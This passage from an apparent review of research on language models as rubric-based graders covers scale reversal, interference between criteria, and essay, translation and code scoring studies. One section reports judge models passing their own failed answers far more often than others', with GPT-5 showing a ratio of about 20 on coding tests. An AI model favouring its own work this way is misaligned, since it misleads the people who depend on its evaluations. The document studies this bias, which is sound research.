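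| Score | QWK, short | QWK, full | Offset, short | Offset, full | Estimated correlation, short | Estimated correlation, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASAP 2.0 overall | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE cohesion | 0.57 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE syntax | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE vocabulary | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
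| ELLIPSE phraseology | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE conventions | 0.22 | 0.20 | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE grammar | 0.20 | 0.16 | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DREsS language | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DREsS organisation | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DREsS content | 0.39 | 0.41 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The estimated correlations hardly changed, except for syntax. On ASAP 2.0, the level descriptions raised the model's scores to about the human average and widened their spread, and QWK rose. On most ELLIPSE criteria, the descriptions made an already strict model stricter, and QWK fell. The full rubric improved agreement with human scores on only one analytic criterion, content on DREsS, where the descriptions removed a small tendency to score too high.

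Llama 3.1 70B was harshest on grammar and conventions, where it scored the ELLIPSE essays about a point too low on a five-point scale. The level descriptions can't be the cause, since the model was just as harsh when it saw only the names of the criteria. Kucia and colleagues suggest that it may have held learners of English to the standard of an ideal native speaker because the prompt didn't give the writers' age or background. Human raters often make allowances for these, possibly by convention.

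Kucia and colleagues also compared scores with essay length. On ASAP 2.0, length correlated at 0.71 with the human scores and 0.47 with those of Llama 3.1 70B. They take the weaker correlation as a sign that the model kept more strictly to the rubric, but the model could also have given too little credit for the fuller development in longer essays. On ELLIPSE, length correlated more strongly with the model's scores (0.33) than with the human scores (0.18).

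### How many human scores it takes to find an offset

An offset is easy to correct once someone has measured it, so Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-scored essays a user would need to detect one. They drew 10,000 random samples of five essays, with replacement, and calculated the average gap between model and human scores in each sample. They then repeated this, adding five essays to the sample size each time, until the middle 95% of the averages at that size no longer included zero.

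On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough for most of the 120 combinations of model, criterion, prompt and part of the collection, and no combination needed more than 85. The median was also small on the other two collections, at ten for ASAP 2.0 and five for DREsS, but one combination in ten needed roughly 175 or more. Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric on ASAP 2.0 needed 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other, because its offset was close to zero and hardly needed correcting.

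Detecting an offset takes far fewer essays than measuring it well. The standard deviation of the gap between two sets of scores is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2 - 2r\,\sigma_H\,\sigma_M}$$

For ELLIPSE grammar with the short prompt, this gives about 0.63 points. The average gap over five essays would then be uncertain by about 0.55 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the model is too harsh, but not to tell whether its scores should be raised by half a point or a point and a half. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 points would take about 150 essays. The correction would still be worthwhile, because removing the whole offset would raise QWK for grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49, by the same approximation.

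### Examples, context and separate requests

Huynh and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to score essays from three ASAP tasks, on four or five criteria per task, and varied what accompanied the rubric in the prompt. In one version, the model scored all the criteria in a single request, and in another it scored each in a separate request. A third also used separate requests but added three scored essays and some context from the raters' guidelines.

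The table shows the Kendall correlation with the human scores, averaged over each task's criteria. A change in strictness alone would not affect these figures.

| Task and model | One request | Separate requests | Separate, with examples and context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1, GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Task 1, Llama | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Task 4, GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Task 4, Llama | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
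| Task 6, GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Task 6, Llama | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o improved with the examples and context but hardly at all with separate requests. Llama showed nearly the opposite pattern, and on three of the five criteria in Task 1 it did significantly worse with the examples and context than with separate requests alone.

Because Huynh and colleagues added the examples and the context together, their results can't show which one helped GPT-4o. The context for Task 1 included a reminder that students could have corrected many of their errors if they'd had time to revise, and that raters learn to read past such errors. A model might not know this without being told.

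They also varied the number of examples, using holistic rubrics that came with 10 to 18 scored essays. Cutting these to three reduced GPT-4o's correlation from 0.44 to 0.39 on Task 1 and very slightly on Task 4, but raised it from 0.63 to 0.64 on Task 6. The examples for Tasks 1 and 4 came with explanations of their scores, while those for Task 6 did not, so the drops may be partly due to losing explanations.

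Separate requests made a much bigger difference when the models checked whether a chatbot had followed each part of an instruction. With all the yes-or-no questions in one request, both models' answers had a correlation of only 0.17 with the human answers, because the models said yes far too readily. With separate requests, the correlation was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model's judgment on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the request, even though the text being judged stays the same.

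Huynh and colleagues also conclude that more complex rubrics tend to lower agreement, but their evidence is weak. Task 1 has a complicated holistic rubric, and GPT-4o agreed less with raters on its overall score than on most of its separate criteria, but Llama agreed more on the overall score than on any of the criteria. The overall scores and the criterion scores also came from different human raters. Those who gave the overall scores on Task 1 were told to ignore spelling and grammar, while conventions was one of the separate criteria.

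### Clearer wording or added examples

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine translation, separates definitions from examples more cleanly. It compares the errors that models marked in 600 English-to-Russian translations with those that professional linguists marked. The marking scheme resembles a rubric, with definitions of each type of error and a five-point severity scale.

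Popov and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions. The brief one contained little more than the task, the severity scale and the output format. The second gave full definitions, and the third added short examples of errors to those definitions. They also tested the third version with two complete translations that several experts had marked together. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, that measure how well the model's marked errors match the experts'.

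| Instructions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 34.2 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Full definitions | 31.2 | 36.0 | 30.9 |
| Full definitions with short examples | 39.3 | 37.5 | 30.7 |
| The same, with two marked translations | 44.8 | 47.2 | 41.1 |

None of the three models did better with full definitions than with brief instructions. Short examples within the definitions noticeably helped only GPT-5.2, while the two marked translations helped all three models. Once GPT-5.2 had the marked translations, the length of the instructions hardly mattered. It scored 45.7 with the brief instructions, compared with 45.5 for one expert measured against another.

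The marked translations mainly led GPT-5.2 to mark more errors. It found 40% of the errors the experts had marked, up from 31%, while the share of its own marks that matched an expert's fell slightly. Even with full definitions, it had evidently been passing over problems that the experts thought worth marking.

Examples seem to help when they show the same standard as the scores the model has to match. When Popov and colleagues used marked translations from an older and less careful set of annotations as examples, GPT-5.2's F1 averaged 37.0, slightly below its result without examples.

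*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) makes a similar comparison on ASAP essays. Removing three scored examples reduced QWK on Task 8 from 0.663 to 0.503, and replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one reduced it on Task 7 from 0.638 to 0.561. The Task 7 result suggests that a detailed rubric can still help a model that has examples. Because the two losses come from different tasks, they don't show that examples matter more than the rubric.

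Rewording the rubric without adding examples has had less success. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying disputed clauses did not bring models' judgments closer to people's. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues, who studied rubrics for research reports and found that including concrete examples in the criteria improved agreement, while having a language model expand the criteria reduced it.

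### Why more rubric text can add so little

Prior knowledge probably explains some of the small effects. The TOEFL rubric is public, and its main ideas, such as clear organisation and relevant examples, appear in many guides to essay writing. A model may need only a few words to recall the rest, which would fit Yoshida's finding that 78 words worked about as well as 375. But prior knowledge can't explain why more detail sometimes made agreement worse.

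Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. Their example prompt lists all the criteria together, so this is possible. But such interference should have made Llama 3.1 70B rank the essays less accurately, and the estimated correlations mostly stayed the same.

It seems more likely that the model read the descriptions more strictly than the human raters did. Without the raters' training, it might take words such as "effective" or "consistent" at face value and rarely give top marks to a language learner. This fits the lower scores for cohesion and phraseology on ELLIPSE, but not the results on ASAP 2.0, where the full rubric led all five models to give higher scores. Whether the full rubric raises or lowers scores evidently depends on the rubric and on how strictly the model scored to begin with.

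*Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring* (Sanghi, 2026), a small study in a journal of high-school research, found a similar difference between strictness and ranking. Two models rated 5,099 passages from student essays as ineffective, adequate or effective. Adding the rubric reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 38% to 30% and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 44% to 52%, but QWK changed by less than 0.03 for both models. Telling the models that most passages were adequate raised accuracy to 58% and 68%, respectively. Rating every passage as adequate would have been 79% accurate, so the models may have improved mostly because they were told how common that rating was.

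Some models' verdicts may also depend little on the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing criteria that doctors had written for judging medical chatbots. They kept the chatbot's answer the same, so an answer that met the original criterion should have failed the reversed one. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one chatbot and 32.2% for answers from another.

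Qwen2.5-7B seems to have judged by its own idea of a good answer, but it was a poor judge in general. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as it should in only 38% of cases. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, despite a manual check. The result is a good reason to test small models before trusting them with a rubric, but it is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

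### Newer models and unfamiliar rubrics

The essay experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier. The translation study is more recent, and its error-marking scheme dates only from 2025, so the models had less chance to learn it in training. Full definitions still did not help them, but the scheme resembles older ones, and the models may have known enough about those to manage with brief instructions.

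A rubric with more specific information gave better results. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 grade 1,200 exam answers from a university operating systems course. Students had to write short commands, for example to find certain files or change who may open them. The instructors had built up the rubric over several terms. For each question, it listed acceptable solutions, common mistakes and the points deducted for each mistake.

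All four models agreed more closely with the three instructors when they had this rubric, and having it made more difference than the choice of model. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89 and an average error of 0.10 points on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. Agreement was lower on questions about more advanced commands.

Some of the improvement may come from the answer key rather than the rubric, if Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues are right that only the prompt with the rubric included a correct answer. However, the prompt they print for the other condition also has a place for one. Either way, the rubric contained information the models could not have worked out. A model may be able to recognize that a missing option makes a command wrong, but it can't infer that this course deducts a quarter of a point for it.

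## Experiments that change what should not affect the score

A model that follows the meaning of a rubric should judge a text the same way after any change that affects neither that meaning nor the quality of the text. It shouldn't matter whether the best score is 5 or 1, which other criteria are in the same request, or who wrote the text. If the judgment does change, something other than the rubric's meaning and the text's quality has influenced it.

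### Making 1 the best score

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, turned the scoring scale upside down. Their test has five steps:

1. The model scores a text on a normal scale, where 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor.
2. It scores the same text on a reversed scale, where 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. The criterion stays the same.
3. The researchers convert the reversed score to the normal scale by subtracting it from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale).
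4. The model scores the text on the normal scale a second time.
5. The researchers calculate how often the score survived the repeat and how often it survived the reversal, and subtract the second figure from the first.

For example, a summary that the model rates as good should get a 4 on the normal scale and a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 6 − 2 = 4. If the model gave a 4 regardless of what the number meant, the converted score would be 2.

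The repeat matters because models don't always give the same score twice, even at zero temperature. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score on 97.7% of repeats and 80.8% of reversals. GPT-5.4 did so on 86.2% of repeats and 81.9% of reversals. Compared with the repeat, reversal lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and only about four for GPT-5.4, a difference that doesn't show in the reversal figures alone.

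The table shows this loss, in percentage points, for all seven models and five collections of texts. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale and the others use five-point scales. Exact matches are harder to get on a longer scale, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
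| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Kim and colleagues set a tolerance of two points, and 30 of the 35 combinations exceeded it. For 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval was also entirely above zero.

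Describing each score level did not solve the problem. The SummEval prompt defines the criterion but describes only the two ends of the scale, while BiGGen-Bench gives a task-specific description of every score. GPT-4o mini lost about the same amount on both, and both Qwen models lost slightly more on BiGGen-Bench.

The losses are real, but they don't mean the models ignored the words. A model that ignored them would match its earlier score only when it gave a 3, so Gemma clearly used the right end of the scale for most summaries. The rankings also suggest that most changes were small. When Kim and colleagues ranked the summarisation systems by average score, Gemma's rankings from the two directions had a Kendall correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.98 for two normal runs. GPT-5.4's rankings agreed as well across directions as they did on a repeat. GPT-4o mini's rankings agreed less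 well, with correlations of 0.82 across directions and about 0.90 on a repeat.

Subtracting the repeat figure also has a drawback, because a model that scored at random would give the same score equally rarely on repeats and reversals, and so would show no loss. GPT-5.4's small loss is therefore only partly reassuring, since it changed its score on 14% of the summaries on an identical repeat.

The exact wording of the reversed prompt is also uncertain, because Kim and colleagues print only the normal version. Under the normal SummEval prompt, the model should give a 5 only if it can hardly find a flaw, and otherwise a 4 or below. Kim and colleagues say the two versions differ only in the score scale, so the reversed prompt presumably reserves the 1 for nearly flawless summaries. If it kept the original sentence instead, it would contradict itself, and some of the loss would come from that.

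Some criteria were more stable than others. On SummEval, six of the seven models lost least on consistency, which measures whether the source article supports the summary's claims, and most on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to invent its own standard when it can check a criterion against another text. That seems reasonable, but there are exceptions. The seventh model, GPT-5.4, lost most on consistency, and on BiGGen-Bench the models lost a lot on safety, even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

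### Averaging over both directions

If the direction of the scale affects the score, one remedy is to score in both directions and average the results. Suppose a summary deserves a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, but the model writes a 5 because it tends to give high numbers. On the reversed scale the correct score is 2, and the same tendency might make the model write a 3, which converts to a 3 on the original scale. The average of 5 and 3 is 4, so the errors cancel. But if the model correctly writes a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to a 4, the average is 4.5 and half of the error remains.

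Averaging brought the scores slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. Gemma's Kendall correlation with the human ratings of the summaries rose from 0.394 to 0.408, and the largest gain for any model was 0.04.

Averaging any two scores reduces random error and breaks ties, so some of this gain may be unrelated to the direction of the scale. Kim and colleagues compared the mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores, using four open models on all five collections. The mixed average was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of model and collection. With Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.8 points more accurate than two normal scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. On SummEval, it agreed with people slightly less well than two normal scores did.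 The method still spares the user an arbitrary choice of direction, though it requires a second request. There is little sign that it removes a bias that ordinary repetition would leave.

### Other ways to number the levels

Researchers choose freely between scales such as 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and −1 to 1. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested 16 scales that differed in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether the model could use decimals, and whether the scale had negative numbers. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments.

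To compare the scales, Jo and colleagues converted every score to a position between 0 and 1:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. A text's position moved by about 0.10 on average, and about 20% of the texts moved to a different third of the scale, for instance from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

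Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a text at 0.6 on a scale with decimals has to move to 0.5 on a three-point scale. If positions were evenly spread, rounding to three points would move them by 0.125 on average, which is most of the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues found when they disallowed decimals on a three-point scale. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.01, but the scores moved by 0.078. Part of that 0.078 is probably random, because the study did not subtract the disagreement that appears when the same scoring is repeated, and its three open models ran at a temperature of 1.

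The effect of negative numbers on the toxicity scores is much less likely to be due to chance. The models put between 47% and 52% of the comments in the top third of scales centred on zero, compared with between 12% and 22% on scales with decimals and no negative numbers. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although the instructions told them to give a harmless comment the lowest score. If a mildly offensive comment gets a 2, that score is 20% of the way up a scale from 0 to 10 but 70% of the way up a scale from −5 to 5, which counts as extremely toxic.

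People make similar mistakes. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked the same question on two scales, 0 to 10 and −5 to 5, with the same words at the ends. Respondents chose the lower half less often when its numbers were negative, because they took a negative number to mean the opposite of the quality, not just its absence. So failing this test does not distinguish models from human raters, though a school or researcher would want to avoid the problem with either.

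When Jo and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with a rubric, the average movement in scores barely changed, staying within 0.007 of the figure without one. The rubric divided each quality into several parts, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, and described low, middling and high evidence for each. The small effect is not very surprising, because the rubric explained what toxicity consists of but not which number each amount of it should get. Having the three open models reason for longer helped only slightly, reducing the movement by at most 0.016.

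### Damage to one quality

A model that applies each criterion separately should lower only its grammar score when a text's grammar gets worse. On the Turkish e-mails, GPT-4o's scores for one criterion often matched the raters' scores for another, which gives reason to doubt that it applies them separately. But real texts that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, so correlations can't show whether the model is confusing the criteria.

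Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, got around this by damaging good texts. They took 1,000 good summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, and had GPT-4 damage each one in 18 ways, each targeting one quality. In one summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet and his friend Brian gives him advice. One damaged version has misspelled words. In another, Brian recommends Apple, though in the source he advised against it. GPT-3.5 then scored every version on 11 criteria. The table shows how many points some of the scores fell.

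| Damage | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Freedom from contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Spelling mistakes had the largest effect on the score they should lower, but they also lowered GPT-3.5's scores for coherence and even informativeness. Contradicting the source had a large effect on every score, including the one for grammar, which should not depend on the source. Two other kinds of damage should each have lowered one score, either coherence or informativeness, but they lowered hardly any scores.

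GPT-4 detected the intended damage better but also changed the unrelated scores more. Hu and colleagues also tried definitions of different lengths, from the criterion's name alone to a description of each score level, and the results were nearly the same. Scores still reacted too strongly to grammar and contradictions even when they gave no criterion. Telling the model to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

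Hu and colleagues checked their expectations by asking 40 people which criteria each kind of damage should affect. With the detailed definitions, the answers matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. But people overlooked repetition, as GPT-3.5 did, even though the definition of fluency mentioned it. Both models are now very old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current ones.

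### Judging criteria together or one at a time

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measures how much a verdict depends on the other criteria in the request. One test compares a verdict given alone with one given as part of the full list. The other three change the list by making it longer, shuffling it, or adding criteria from an unrelated task.

The hardest test used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which doctors wrote yes-or-no criteria. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of the criteria whether it judged them one at a time or as a full list, but all the verdicts for a conversation matched in only 36% of conversations. These figures are consistent, since ten criteria that each had an independent 88.7% chance of matching would all match about 30% of the time. Randomness can't account for the changes, because every model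 gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the same request was repeated.

On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between the scores Qwen3-32B gave when judging criteria separately and when judging them together grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Shuffling the criteria left all of Qwen3-14B's scores unchanged for only 26% of the answers, and adding irrelevant criteria left all of Qwen3-32B's scores unchanged for only 20%.

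In one case, Qwen3-14B scored the same answer differently depending on whether it judged the criteria separately or together. The answer, to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics, was plausible but gave no source. Judging one criterion at a time, the model gave it 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support, and wrote that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. When it judged the criteria together, it gave the answer a 4 for comprehension and a 2 for factual support, and wrote that there was no evidence at all.

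To fix this, the researchers trained the model to reason about each criterion in a list as it would alone. On ResearchQA, this raised the share of answers on which all of Qwen3-8B's scores matched from 22% to 59%. But the more consistent scores were not necessarily more accurate. On HealthBench, the trained Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's less often than before training (73% against 77%), while the trained Qwen3-14B's agreed slightly more often.

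Judging each criterion separately isn't always better, either. Before this training, the two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 a little more when they judged the criteria together. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria may provide useful context, and their method can't distinguish the effect of that context from interference.

Finding out which way is more accurate requires knowing the right verdicts. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 judgments about whether a chatbot's answer met a particular requirement of the user's instructions. On a sample of these, they had two models judge each answer's requirements either together or one at a time, with or without first writing out their reasons. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones.

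| Model | Together, verdict only | Together, with reasons | Separately, verdict only | Separately, with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.40% | 70.44% | 75.47% | 82.17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.95% | 69.90% | 68.95% | 77.38% |

Separate judging was clearly better for both models. Huynh and colleagues also found a large improvement when models checked a chatbot's answers with separate requests, although the same change made little difference to essay scores.

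However, the way Pan and colleagues chose their cases probably exaggerates the gap. They first had four models judge the requirements together, and threw out every requirement on which the four agreed. This removed many of the cases that are easy to judge together. The same models then judged the remaining requirements one at a time, and if all four now agreed, their verdict was treated as correct. So 2,034 of the 3,486 correct answers are the verdicts models reached by judging separately. For the other 1,452, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and had to reach the same verdict. Separate judging also did better on these harder cases, which is more convincing evidence for it. Two people checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85% of them.

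The method also affected how much the judges disagreed. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 each judged the same answers from a small chatbot against the same requirements. When all the requirements were in one request and the judges wrote no reasons, GPT-4o gave the chatbot 80% and GPT-5.1 gave it 55%. When each requirement had its own request and the judges wrote reasons, the three scores still ranged from 62% to 74%.

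### Texts that the judge wrote

No rubric in these studies mentions the author of the text, so a model should not score its own work more leniently than anyone else's. Earlier, GPT-4o scored its own uses for a shoe higher than the students', but mostly because its own were more detailed. Higher scores are harder to explain this way when a program can check whether the text meets the criterion.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two sets of criteria of this kind. IFEval contains 541 requests with instructions such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the program either passes or fails. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged everyone's answers. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge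 wrongly marked them as met:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. General leniency does not affect the ratio if it raises both rates by the same factor.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. The clearest large ratio was 1.30, for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 had a higher ratio, 1.47, but its confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53 includes 1. Ratios on LiveCodeBench were often much higher, including 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

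GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the tests, more than any other judge. Its ratio of 20 also means that it passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures, since it can't have passed more than 100% of its own. Its own failures may have been harder to spot, because a model that programs well makes subtler mistakes.

Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping the programs according to how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in every group that contained failures of its own, so difficulty does not explain most of it. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 7.35 among the easiest programs but only 1.13 among the hardest.

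A model may also misunderstand a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it. This would be a serious flaw in a judge, but not favouritism. The controls for difficulty can't rule it out, because they use the average of all the judges. However, nine open models also had to guess whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, their combined ratio was 1.88 for answers they recognised as their own and 0.72 for the rest. Recognising an answer may make a model more lenient, or a model may recognise programs based on reasoning like its own and make the same mistakes when judging them.

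On HealthBench's more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than expected from its general strictness, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama models scored their own responses more harshly than those of other models. The reference for this comparison was a majority vote of five models, which is weaker than a program's check.

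A panel of judges from five companies reduced the problem but did not remove it. Taking a majority vote lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18. The judges shared some mistakes. Even on tests that every program had failed, they agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to mark as passes.

Judging one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference on IFEval than judging the whole list, possibly because a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure. More reasoning did not reduce GPT-5's ratio. Comparing two answers directly was much worse than either way of using the criteria.

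### Predicting the verdict without the text

Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B had given on medical answers from four chatbots. The classifier saw only the wording of each HealthBench criterion, not the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy on new criteria was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the chatbot, while guessing would give 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the right measure because the verdicts were so lopsided that, for one chatbot, always predicting the more common verdict would have been correct 89% of the time.

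Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, few answers will state the exact starting dose of a second-line drug, while nearly all will be in the user's language. Bagaria and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that nobody should be able to recover the correct verdict without seeing the answer.

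The patterns available to the classifier fit this innocent explanation fairly well. Longer criteria were more often unmet, perhaps because they asked for more. Words such as "fail" and "not" were also more common in unmet criteria. Some HealthBench criteria describe a fault, such as giving inaccurate information, and a decent answer should not meet those.

Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain their result, and do not claim that the wording caused the verdicts. To show an error, they would need correct verdicts for the same answers, for example from doctors. If the classifier could predict the doctors' verdicts just as well, its success would reflect the criteria rather than the judge. If it could predict where Qwen2.5-7B and the doctors disagreed, that would be good evidence that the wording was misleading the judge.

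Their experiment with paired answers, described in the previous section, is more direct because the criterion stays the same. In 18% of the pairs, Qwen2.5-7B passed the answer written to violate the criterion and failed the one written to meet it. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but the difficulty of the criterion can't explain a reversed verdict.

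## What a rubric can leave undecided

A model makes a mistake when it passes an answer that violates a criterion and fails one that meets it. Many other disagreements are harder to call mistakes, because a rater can understand the rubric perfectly and still have to choose between scores. A word in the rubric may have several meanings, or one meaning with no clear boundary. The rubric may also list its criteria without explaining how to combine them.

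### Several meanings and blurred boundaries

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous term such as "harmful" has several separate meanings, since the harm can be physical, emotional or reputational. A vague term such as "tall" has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. Many terms are both. Even if a rubric limits "harmful" to emotional harm, the rater still has to decide how upsetting a text must be to count.

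Rubrics for student work can be ambiguous or vague. The word "trait" in the reading question about Rose was ambiguous, while "specific" support in the invented essay rubric is mainly vague. A named study is specific and "experts agree" is not, but "a survey of teenagers" is somewhere in between.

A definition can remove ambiguity, for instance by stating that a trait is a lasting part of someone's character. It usually can't remove vagueness, because it contains vague words too, such as "lasting". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a content policy can define harm clearly and still leave it uncertain whether many posts are harmful enough to remove.

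An essay in 3:16 AM on vagueness in educational assessment draws on epistemicism, the view that a vague word has a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. If that is right, training and finer criteria can reduce ambiguity and random error, but they can't reveal the boundary. Examiners can still agree on a cutoff without knowing the true boundary, just as a country can set its voting age at 18 without believing that maturity begins on a birthday. The trained raters on the sixth-grade writing test agreed closely even though their rubric relied on the word "effectively".

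Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main concern is what they call ambiguity collapse, in which a model picks one interpretation without telling anyone that there were others. They discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who had several models apply the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues wanted to refine the principles until the models agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the disagreement reflects a real choice between defensible moral views, and that agreement among the models would only hide that choice.

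This is convincing for contested words like "harmful" or "fair", but less so for a school test, where examiners have the authority to choose one meaning and students need them to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to settle on an interpretation to be useful.

They also describe finding borderline cases by having a model judge a post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, a person reviews the post. Someone writing a rubric could do the same with essays. But models also change their scores when only the numbering of the scale changes, so inconsistent verdicts would not prove that an essay is borderline.

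### Combining the criteria

A rubric can leave the result open even when every word is clear and everyone agrees on the criterion scores. Suppose that two essays receive these scores, and that a school calculates a weighted average:

| Essay | Content | Organisation | Language | Average with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Average with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
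| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

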